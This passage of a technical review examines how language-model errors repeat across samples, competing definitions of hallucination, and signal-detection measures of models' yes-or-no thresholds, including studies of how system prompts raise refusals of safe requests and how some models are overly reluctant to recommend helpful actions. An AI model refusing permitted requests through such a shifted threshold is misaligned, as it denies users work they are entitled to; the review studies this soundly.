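An agreement-based detector can do well or badly depending on how many of a model's errors repeat. Its overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on errors that vary and errors that repeat, weighted by the share of each. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. It would score 0.71 overall if 40% of the errors repeated, and 0.50 if 90% did.

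Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) provide one estimate of that share in *When Models Hesitate*. They gave 130 tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and sampled five answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. The tasks were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a strict format. The counts below are for majority answers.

| Five samples | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
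|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 381 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one different | 38 | 61 | 61.6% |

Disagreement was a useful warning. It accompanied 61 of the 101 errors and only 38 of the 419 right answers. But the other 40 errors came with complete agreement. For the tasks with a strict format, Arana and colleagues recorded only whether each output obeyed the instruction, so five outputs that broke it in different ways would count as the same answer. Some of the 40 errors would probably also have varied with more than five samples per task.

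In harder tests with stronger models, the share of false answers that repeat can be much higher. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results from five samples per question on the American law school admission test. The strongest models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of 1,037 practice questions, and when they missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option every time. A majority vote corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers. On a separate official test of 77 questions, these models made few errors and repeated each one in all five samples.

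One possible reason is that newer models usually write out their reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. The model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training, stay the same in both modes, so differences in size or training data cannot explain the result. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question at a temperature of 0.6 and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched:

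C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the question, and nₐ is the number of those that are answer a. If three of five wrong answers are a and the other two are b, C is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4), or 0.4.

Reasoning increased the average C in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five question sets. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to questions with at least two wrong answers in both modes, so it is not just because the reasoning mode fails on different questions.

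Reasoning also made errors much less common, which matters more to a user. The smaller model gave two or more wrong answers on 117 of the MATH-500 problems with reasoning off, and on 25 with it on. Multiplying these counts by C gives the expected number of problems on which two randomly chosen wrong answers would match, about 44 without reasoning and 13 with it. Repeated errors therefore became a larger share of a much smaller total. Agreement between samples remained a good guide to which answers were right, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.96 across the two models and both modes.

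Ding (2026) reports a far less reassuring figure in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate computer science course each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases.

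The 48% is probably not a good estimate of how often confident answers are wrong in general. Ding notes that some of the questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer listed as correct. In a smaller test on 48 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7's majority answer was right on only 58%. In Althoubi's study, the far weaker Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, got at least half its samples right on 66% of the full set. The samples are small and the methods differ, but faulty answer keys or a problem with the set-up could have inflated Ding's error rates.

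When Ding reordered the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across three orderings on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Like a pairwise judge with position bias, a model can therefore choose option C on every run but choose different content when the options are reordered.

Different companies' models also shared some errors. Of the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10. Ding estimated that they would match 38% of the time by chance. This result supports Kishore's warning that different models may share the same flaws. It is also compatible with Tan and colleagues' overlap of 9.6%, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and a question with four options has only three wrong answers.

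More consistent models are not necessarily safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more consistent were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the model was vulnerable, so the measure could help compare models but not identify which answers to distrust.

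### Gene lists that matched on every run

Models can also repeat errors when the prompt contains the data and they don't have to recall it. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to select genes from a fixed table comparing gene activity in lung tumours and lymph nodes. For each gene, the table gave the size of the difference and a p-value adjusted to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the selected genes.

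Riasat ran each prompt ten times and compared lists of genes using the Jaccard index:

J = number of genes on both lists / number of genes on either list

A value of 1 means identical lists and 0 means no genes in common.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select genes with FDR up to 0.05: match with reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Select genes with FDR from 0.05 to 0.10: match with reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
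| Choose the top 20 of 127 borderline genes: match with reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Same top-20 task: match between repeated runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 20 under two sets of instructions: match between them | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Rank genes: identifiers per run that were not in the table | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In the top-20 task, each of the three models repeated its own list on every run, but one list matched the reference perfectly, one matched it slightly and one didn't match it at all. The experiment gives only weak evidence about how often the models make stable mistakes.

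Riasat set the temperature to zero, so the ten lists would be expected to match whether the model gave its answer a high or a low probability. Riasat also does not say whether each run began in a new session or whether a service might have returned stored responses, as happened to Anand. Because the ten runs are not independent draws, the limit of 26% for ten matching samples does not apply. The results also do not show how the lists would vary at an ordinary temperature.

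The reference for the top-20 task is also open to dispute. The prompt asked the models to use both the size of the difference and the adjusted p-value, but the reference ranked genes by p-value alone. A Jaccard index of 0.14 means that GPT-5.2's list shared 5 of its 20 genes with the reference. Some or all of the other 15 may be there because the model considered the size of the difference, as the prompt requested. Gemini's perfect score means that it chose the same genes as a ranking that left out the size of the difference.

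By Kishore's rule, Riasat's two sets of top-20 instructions use different criteria, although Riasat describes them as differing only slightly in wording. One asked for both the size of the difference and p-values, while the other asked for the size of the difference first, with p-values only to break ties. Gemini kept just 3 of its 20 genes when the instructions changed, which may be a correct response to a different request.

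In the first task, no gene in the table had an FDR of 0.05 or less, so the right answer was an empty list. GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored 1.00, evidently because they returned empty lists, which Riasat counted as a match. Claude's score of 0 suggests that it listed genes when it should have listed none, although Riasat describes Claude as failing to recover the significant genes.

The second task best illustrates a shifted threshold, which shows in the sizes of the lists. The reference list had 35 genes. Riasat also reports the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared genes by the length of the shorter list. Gemini's overlap coefficient of 1.00 and Jaccard index of 0.28 together imply that it returned all 35 genes plus about 90 others. The table had 127 genes with an FDR between 0.05 and 0.15, so Gemini may have returned them all, as if the upper limit had been 0.15 instead of 0.10.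 GPT-5.2's Jaccard index of 0.47 and overlap coefficient of 0.74 fit a list of about 46 genes that included 26 from the reference and missed 9. A looser limit would add genes but not remove any, so GPT-5.2's errors were at least partly disagreement about particular genes.

Claude's results suggest that it may not have received the full table. On every run of the ranking task, it returned 20 identifiers that were not in the table. It also matched none of the reference genes in the other tasks and gave the same top 20 under both sets of instructions. A model that had received only part of the table, or none of it, might do this when told to return 20 genes. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a full table could be very long. Riasat does not say how many rows the models received or report checking that they arrived. Asking each model for the number of rows and the p-values of a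 few named genes would have shown whether it was missing data or had the complete table and still invented identifiers.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Riasat calls Claude's made-up identifiers hallucinations even though they recurred on every run. In this broad sense, the word covers output that is false or unsupported by the input, however often the model repeats it. Tan and colleagues likewise treat "hallucination detection" as another name for deciding whether an answer is factually correct, though they prefer "error detection" because the first term is ambiguous.

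*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) uses "hallucination" much more narrowly, saying that a model hallucinates only when prompts with the same meaning lead to different answers. It calls a wrong answer that stays the same "incorrectness" and attributes it to bias or missing knowledge.

They measure this kind of instability by writing k paraphrases of a prompt, running each at temperature zero and finding the share of answers that match the most common one:

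paraphrase consistency = largest number of matching answers / k

If six of ten paraphrases lead to the same answer, the paraphrase consistency is 0.6. The calculation doesn't use a reference answer, so a false answer can score as high as a true one.

In their own example, they asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, for the largest planet. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and its consistency was 0.2. They then compressed the model by removing about a third of its parameters and retraining it to imitate a larger one. The compressed model's consistency was 0.6, because six of its answers were "the largest planet is the sun". By their definition, the compressed model hallucinated less on this question, even though its most common answer was false.

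The experiments are weak evidence about language models in general. Qwen3-0.6B has only 0.6 billion parameters and is far less capable than the models most people use. Flouro and Chadwick also have a commercial interest in showing that compression makes models more reliable, because they work at SparseTech, which is developing the compression method, and they describe the work as patent pending.

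Their figures are also hard to reconcile. They report that compression raised average consistency from 23.8% to 55.9%, but in a separate table for the same two models, it rose only from 29.6% to 31.6% on arithmetic and fell from 44.0% to 23.2% on factual questions. They do not explain the difference. They attribute the factual result to the compressed model settling on stable but wrong answers, but lower consistency means its answers were less stable. They warn that consistency should always appear alongside accuracy but report no accuracy figures. They also mention that the original model's arithmetic answers varied in format, so some of the apparent disagreement may be between answers with the same meaning. Semantic entropy's grouping step addresses this problem.

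A good argument for the narrow definition is that arbitrary errors and learned falsehoods have different causes and need different remedies, which a single word for both can hide. Farquhar and colleagues make the same argument, but they keep "hallucination" as the broad term and use "confabulation" for the arbitrary kind. The argument for the broad definition is that a person who receives one answer cannot see whether the model would repeat it, and a made-up legal precedent does the same damage in court either way.

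Farquhar and colleagues' confabulations change when the random seed changes and the wording stays fixed, whereas Flouro and Chadwick's hallucinations change when the wording changes and there is no deliberate randomness. A model could repeat an answer in every sample of one prompt and give a different one when someone rephrases the question.

The claim that "hallucinations live in variance" is true by definition for Flouro and Chadwick, who count only false answers that vary as hallucinations. Under the broad definition, it is a factual claim about how errors divide, and the evidence is against it as a general rule. In Arana and colleagues' tests, 61 errors came with varying answers and 40 with identical ones. On the law school test, the strongest models' errors mostly repeated.

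Measuring how many errors survive rewording requires a different experiment. Ding's data come close to one because the participants wrote their own prompts. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, which means at least 80% of its samples agreed and at most 30% were right. Each question had only two or three participants per model on average, and faulty answer keys would inflate the figure. Any genuine errors among these would count as hallucinations under the broad definition, but under Flouro and Chadwick's only if further rewording changed the answer.

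## Yes-or-no decisions: ability to discriminate and readiness to say yes

Selecting genes, as in Riasat's study, is a series of yes-or-no decisions. A model can go wrong by applying the wrong limit or by misjudging particular genes, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, separates them.

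The theory supposes that each item supplies some amount of evidence, and that the observer answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Items that deserve a yes supply more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so every threshold produces some mistakes. A hit is a yes to an item that deserves one, and a false alarm is a yes to an item that does not. If H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate,

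d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two groups' average evidence, in units of the spread within each group. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c is conservative, meaning the observer needs more evidence before answering yes.

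The table shows a model with a d′ of 1.5 at three thresholds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of undeserving items that get a no.

| Threshold c | Hits | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 60% | 11% | 75% |
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% |
| −0.5 | 89% | 40% | 75% |

At +0.5 the model should say yes more often, and at −0.5 less often, but the accuracies are the same. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from When2Call, a test of whether a model should call an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool and Phi called it on most examples.

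A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell the groups apart. A negative d′ means it ranks them in the wrong order. Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread* that no shift of the threshold can cause this reversal.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the formulas to 13 models' refusals of safe and unsafe requests, counting a refusal as a yes. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Average c was 0.55 when the prompt favoured direct answers and 0.30 when it favoured refusal, and c was lower under the refusal prompt for all 13 models. At a d′ of 2.4, such a shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The type of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′. The three strongest models were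 tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual results are rough.

### Computing the evidence by rule

Most benchmarks label items only as yes or no, so a model's c depends on which items the benchmark contains. Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions for which a rule also computes how strong the evidence is. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise.

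The rule gives the situation a number v, with 0 as the goal, and gives the tool a direction δ (+1 or −1) and a strength μ (1, 2 or 3). The evidence score is how much closer to the goal the tool would bring things:

ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is yes if ΔU is above zero. Dong and colleagues arranged many of the questions in sets of four, with two tools and two states:

| | Very dry room (v = −2) | Dangerously wet room (v = +3) |
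|---|---|---|
| Humidifier (adds 2) | 2 − 0 = +2, yes | 3 − 5 = −2, no |
| Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) | 2 − 5 = −3, no | 3 − 0 = +3, yes |

All four questions need the same knowledge of the tools, and whether each tool is right depends only on the state of the room. A model that ignores the state will tend to give both humidifier questions the same answer and get one wrong.

Language models assigned each tool's direction and strength. When a model from another family re-rated 150 tools, it chose the same strength for only 67% of them, but was never more than one level away. Dong and colleagues altered the ratings to match this rate of disagreement, and the ranking of the tested models barely changed.

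They tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, because a model that discriminates well quickly switches from mostly no to mostly yes as the evidence improves. The crossing point τ, where the curve reaches 50%, measures the threshold. Of the 39 models tested without written-out reasoning, 21 had a well-determined threshold, and 18 of those were conservative.

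### How stable the threshold is

When Dong and colleagues split the questions at random into halves, the two halves gave nearly the same ranking of models. The split-half reliability was 0.96 for the slope and 0.99 for the threshold, and it stayed above 0.9 when they kept questions about the same situation together. This tests whether the result depends on the choice of questions. To test repeatability, they reran nine models with a different random seed, and the answers matched on 93% to 100% of questions.

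Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B have thresholds on opposite sides of zero, at +2.18 and −1.10. The published accuracies imply that the earlier release answered yes for about 44% of the actions where yes was correct and 22% of those where it was not. For the later release, the rates were 76% and 48%. The formulas above give d′ of about 0.6 for the earlier release and 0.8 for the later one, and c of about +0.5 and −0.3. The releases therefore differed mainly in their readiness to say yes.

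Rewording the question also left most thresholds on the same side of zero. Under each of five alternatives to "a wise choice", such as asking whether the tool was appropriate, at least 15 of the 16 models tested remained conservative. However, the median threshold fell by 0.08 to 0.87, depending on the wording.

Part of this conservatism was a preference for the word "no". Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where "no" means that the person should act. This preference, b, makes a model look more reluctant to act on the original question and less reluctant on the reversed one. If τ_d is the threshold on the evidence itself, the two measured thresholds are τ_d + b and τ_d − b. For Qwen3.5-9B these were +3.37 and about −2.72, so τ_d is 0.32 and b is 3.04. Nearly all of its apparent caution therefore came from its preference for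 "no". The same was true of two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, but the other twelve models tested were still conservative after correcting for b.

A logistic curve also describes the answers imperfectly. The table gives the median yes-rate of the 21 models at each evidence score.

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

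The rate jumps once, between −1 and 0, and is roughly flat on either side. The models responded to whether a tool worked in the right direction but not to how much it would help. In nine of the 21, the observed rate never reached 50%, so τ lies on a part of the fitted curve that the data don't reach. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign of τ and the models' ranking by τ.

The models' yes-rate on helpful actions was near 50%, but the reruns are evidence that they weren't undecided about each one, because undecided answers would match only about half the time. The nine models that Dong and colleagues ran twice must have consistently accepted some helpful actions and rejected others. The evidence score doesn't capture this item-specific disagreement. However, the sampling settings exaggerated the consistency because they discarded unlikely words, so a model would always give an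 answer that had at least 80% of the probability.

A model's FLIPACT threshold also did not reliably predict its threshold on other benchmarks. Sensitivity on FLIPACT correlated with d′ on three of four other benchmarks at 0.67 to 0.70. For the threshold, two of the four correlations were almost zero and a third was 0.19. The fourth was 0.51, but it fell to 0.21 without three of the 18 models. The answer format can also affect the threshold. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text, had a c of −1.15 on When2Call when it judged whether to call the tool. When it could also choose to ask the user a question or decline, its c was +0.02.

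### Moving the threshold on purpose

If threshold and sensitivity are separate properties, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues first tried steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs. They found the direction in those activations that distinguished questions a model answered yes from questions it answered no, then added a multiple of that direction to the activations. With steering, Mistral-Small-24B called the tool on 55% of When2Call examples, up from 37%, and its c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. Four other models moved the same way by smaller amounts.

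This first test could not have revealed a large loss of sensitivity, because Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its starting value. The effect was also less general than the results from the five models suggest. Eleven of the sixteen models moved significantly towards acting, and only four of those passed all the checks that the chosen direction was responsible.

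In a second test, they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves (distillation), then removed the steering and tested the models on new questions.

| Model | Slope a, before and after | Threshold τ, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, 0.55 | +2.33, −2.11 | 60%, 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, 0.73 | +1.88, +0.86 | 65%, 70% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.36, 0.35 | +2.17, +0.30 | 59%, 61% |
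| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, 0.42 | +3.47, +0.19 | 59%, 62% |

None of the changes in slope was statistically significant, although a meaningful change remains possible for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Steering with a random direction of the same size had little effect. Training on the correct answers instead raised the slope by 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points, and also moved the threshold.

On six other benchmarks, the distilled models also became more ready to act. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.012 on the five where it was available. It depends only on how a model ranks the items, so moving the threshold cannot affect it. Accuracy generally rose where a model had been too conservative and fell or stayed about the same where it had been too permissive. Mistral already said yes too often on the When2Tool benchmark, and its balanced accuracy there fell by about ten points.

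On FLIPACT, most of the shift reversed when the question was reversed, so the models had mainly learned to prefer "yes". They had also learned something more general, since on two benchmarks without a yes-or-no answer, the two models Dong and colleagues checked moved further towards acting than copies trained simply to favour "yes".

d′ can rise without any improvement in discrimination. On QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve, Qwen3-8B's d′ rose by 0.72 after distillation while its AUROC fell slightly. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence has the same spread for both kinds of problem. When the spreads differ, moving the threshold is enough to change d′.

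### Where the flips fall

All these measurements can come from a single run. If a second run gives some different answers, the items on which they change show what kind of noise the model has. Let xᵢ be the evidence that item i supplies on average, k the threshold and σ the standard deviation of the run noise. If the noise is normal and independent, the chance of a yes is

pᵢ = Φ((xᵢ − k)/σ)

where Φ is the inverse of z. As with the pairwise verdicts, two runs disagree about the item with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The table gives this probability for two amounts of noise, with distances and noise in units of the spread between items.

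| Distance of item from threshold | Small noise (σ = 0.2) | Large noise (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 43% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 27% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 4.5% |

With small noise, nearly all the flips fall on borderline items. With large noise, clear items flip as well.

The rounding differences that remain at temperature zero are an example of small noise. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that, in a test of a very small Qwen model, processing sequences in batches of 32 instead of one at a time changed 62 of 32,640 word choices. All 62 changes occurred where the logits of the top two words were less than 0.05 apart, as they were in only 4% of the choices.

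The same pattern holds for whole answers. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 3,380 questions at temperature zero. Restarting the software changed whether the answer was right on 1.4% of questions, and reordering the questions changed it on 1.7%. Rane then turned on speed features that should not affect the answers. The 10% of questions with the narrowest gaps between the top two words accounted for 70% of the resulting flips. Storing the model's numbers less precisely, a larger disturbance, flipped 3.4% of outcomes. The gaps predicted those flips less well because questions with moderate gaps changed too.

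Random sampling adds more noise. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests were not treated the same way every time. Requests that a model complied with more often were less stable, and Larsen interprets these as borderline cases. That relationship is partly automatic, because a model that complies with a request half the time cannot be stable on it. Comparing topics avoids this problem. About 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm, plausibly because the rules on reproducing text are less clear-cut to a model.

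Flips on clear items suggest a broader problem than flips on borderline ones. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that when a safety policy was reworded without changing its meaning, 18% to 43% of judges' flips occurred on unambiguous cases. One case had the same verdict in the original run and three reruns, then flipped when an irrelevant exception was moved to the start of the policy. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), verdicts changed on 37.0% of items that divided human annotators and 26.6% of items on which they were unanimous. An item that is clear to people may be near a model's threshold, so the model's probabilities are a better guide than human agreement to which items are borderline for it.

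A shifted threshold also produces flips near the old boundary, so a flip's location alone doesn't show that it is noise. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) examines yes-or-no questions put to models that process images and text. Adding irrelevant text changed the margin between yes and no from m to roughly αm + β, which moves the boundary to −β/α on the original scale. For example, if α is 0.8 and β is −0.4, items with original margins between 0 and 0.5 change from yes to no, and none change the other way. Run noise would flip items near the boundary in both directions, and another run would flip different items.

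### How run noise lowers measured sensitivity

Run noise widens the spread of evidence in both groups without moving their averages apart. If μ is the distance between the averages and the spread between items is 1, a single run gives

d′ = μ / √(1 + σ²)

*Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* uses the same relationship in a model of people who see each stimulus twice. Under this relationship, a language model with a d′ of 1.5 might have an underlying μ of 2.1, with run noise as large as the spread between items. The noise divides c by the same factor, so the language model's bias also looks smaller than it is.

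A threshold that varies from trial to trial has the same effect as noisy evidence, because adding noise to the evidence is equivalent to subtracting the same noise from the threshold. Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, simulated observers with constant true sensitivity. Measured d′ was 1.09 when the threshold was steady and lower when it fluctuated. Fluctuation also flattened the curve relating evidence to yes-rate, so it would reduce the slope that Dong and colleagues use.

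A threshold that moves for a whole run is easier to recognise, because it raises or lowers the run's overall yes-rate. With a thousand items, independent noise would give that rate a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points.

Researchers who study human vision show people the same images twice, as in *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*. They use accuracy and the agreement between the two passes to estimate how much of the variation is run noise. The same method can show how much run noise contributes to a language model's low d′. Suppose a model has 60% hits and 11% false alarms, with equal numbers of yes and no items. If its answers never change between runs, run noise does not cause its errors. If half the variance within each group is run noise, two runs would disagree on about 23% of items. Taking the majority answer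 over many runs would then give 64% hits and 4% false alarms, raising balanced accuracy from 75% to 80%.

A low d′ from one run therefore does not show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. But noise does not explain the low d′ values on FLIPACT, at least for the nine models with a second run. At the earlier Mistral release's hit and false-alarm rates, if the two runs disagreed on 7% of questions, noise would have lowered d′ by only about 2%. These nine models may not have known what the tools do, or may have known and failed to apply that knowledge.

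### Is temperature a threshold?

Temperature changes the probabilities of a model's possible answers but not the logits behind them. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compares this with paying people more for hits or fining them for false alarms, which moves their threshold (c) but not their ability to discriminate (sensitivity). If the comparison holds, changing the temperature should shift c without changing sensitivity.

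For one-word yes-or-no answers, the formula for word choice predicts that temperature behaves like run noise. Raising it flattens the curve of yes rate against logit difference without moving the point where the curve crosses 50%. When the logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by 2, the yes rate is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 73% at a temperature of 2. When it falls short by 2, the rates are 12% and 27%. With equal logits, the rate is 50% at any temperature. If the logit of "yes" were 2 higher than that of "no" for every deserving item and 2 lower for every other item, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would lower d′ from 2.4 to 1.2.

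Cacioli tested the prediction on a different task, answering open-ended factual questions. The evidence was the average log-probability of the words in a model's own answer, and sensitivity was how well this separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Three small models each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 168,000 answers. Cacioli registered in advance both the prediction and a method for setting the largest change in sensitivity that would count as no change. The limits set this way were at most 0.016 in AUROC.

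Both the threshold and sensitivity rose with temperature. The AUROC increased by between 0.071 and 0.146 across the three models and two sets of questions. Accuracy fell at the same time. On one set, the Llama base model's accuracy dropped from 59.2% to 33.6% while its AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857.

A higher temperature changes the model's answers without adding to its knowledge, whereas in an experiment with people the stimulus stays the same when the payments change. The model chooses improbable words more often, and the resulting wrong answers may be easier to recognise by their low probability. Cacioli concludes that temperature changes more than the threshold.

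The absolute figures are less reliable than the direction of the result. A human check found that the scoring software often marked correct answers as wrong, with a missed-match rate of 30.1%. Cacioli argues that these errors affected all temperatures equally because the same questions produced the same wordy answers each time, but this argument is hard to reconcile with the finding that temperature changes the answers.

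## The same model on different datasets: authorship, portraits and harmful content

A model's threshold on FLIPACT did not predict its threshold on other benchmarks well, and Sunkavalli's essay graders changed severity between the Brazilian and American essays. Such a change has at least four possible causes. The datasets may contain different shares of items that deserve a yes, or one may have harder items. The model's threshold may have moved. Or the model may apply the same rule to both datasets, while the features it relies on mean different things in each. Rerunning the model cannot distinguish these causes, because all four can produce the same errors on every run.

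### A different share of positives

Suppose that a model says yes to 90% of the items that deserve it and 30% of those that do not. If π is the share of items that deserve a yes, then

accuracy = 0.9π + 0.7(1 − π)

share labelled yes = 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π)

| Items that deserve a yes | Accuracy | Items labelled yes | Difference from true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 36% | +26 points |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | +10 points |
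| 90% | 88% | 84% | −6 points |

The model's hit and false-alarm rates are the same in every row, but it overcounts on the first two datasets and undercounts on the third. Its average offset is therefore a poor guide to a dataset with a different share of positives. The two rates are better suited to comparison because the hit rate is calculated only from positives and the false-alarm rate only from negatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) assumes that both rates are the same in the test set as in the labelled sample used to measure the judge's errors, but allows the share of positives to differ.

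A model's missed cases and false alarms can also cancel exactly at one particular true share of positive cases. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets at temperature zero. One, Zephyr, labelled 43.0% of 500 tweets as hate speech, which was the true share. Its error rates imply that it missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285. At the same error rates, it would label about 28% of tweets as hate speech in a collection where the true share was 10%.

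### Harder items or a moved threshold

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had models decide whether to flag each item in samples from seven collections. Each sample had about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, which removed the effect of differences in the share of harmful items.

On a harder dataset, a model makes more errors of both kinds. In ToxiChat, a collection of dialogues, Qwen2.5-32B missed 6% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. In BeaverTails, a collection of prompts with responses, the rates were 18% and 30%. The model's d′ fell from 3.1 to 1.4.

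When the threshold moves, one kind of error becomes rarer and the other more common. Mistral-7B missed 38% of the harmful items in BeaverTails and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. In Aegis, a collection of prompts and conversations, it missed 4% and wrongly flagged 65%. Its d′ was similar on both (1.1 and 1.4), but c fell from +0.2 to −1.1.

c can change even when the model requires the same amount of evidence, because changing the items can move the midpoint at which c is zero. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, for example, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 198 portraits, one at a time, to 19 models that process images and text. The portraits were 66 real photographs and two AI versions of each, one from ChatGPT-4o and one from Google's Imagen 3.

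GPT-5.5 detected 71.2% of the ChatGPT portraits and 86.4% of the Imagen ones. Its overall score implies that it mislabelled about 4.5% of the real photographs as AI. Comparing each generator's portraits with those photographs gives d′ = 2.2 and c = 0.57 for ChatGPT, and d′ = 2.8 and c = 0.30 for Imagen. All the images were in one test with the same instructions, so there was no reason for the threshold to differ between generators. The ChatGPT portraits were harder to recognise as AI, which lowered d′ and raised c.

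The reference can also differ between datasets, because each of Hu's collections has its own definition of harmful content. To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 re-label 25 items from each of six collections. On five, both models agreed closely with the original labels (κ of at least 0.84). On the sixth, Aegis, their agreement with the original labels was only 0.68 and 0.61, although they agreed with each other at 0.91. Some of Mistral's apparent change of threshold on Aegis may therefore come from the labels.

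### When the same cue points the other way

A model can also do worse than chance on one dataset and better than chance on another. Laubrock asked six open models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether a human or an AI had written German texts. Laubrock tested each as a base model, trained only to predict text, and again after the post-training that turns it into an assistant.

The texts came from three corpora. The first had 300 short chat messages, 61 by students and 239 by AI models imitating a group chat. The second had 103 segments from 14 newspaper articles, some by a local journalist and some by GPT-5.4. The third had 119 chapter summaries taken from textbooks, each paired with one by ChatGPT.

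For each text, Laubrock measured how strongly the model preferred the answer "AI" to "human", using the log-probabilities of the two words. Sensitivity then follows from the AUROC of this preference:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

The table gives d′ for the post-trained models.

| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.72 | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.81 | +0.07 | +0.68 |
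| Qwen3 8B | −0.80 | −1.01 | −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.28 | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.70 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 | +0.04 | +0.39 |

Qwen's −1.01 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.24, meaning that in about three quarters of comparisons between an AI segment and a human one, its preference for "AI" was stronger for the human segment.

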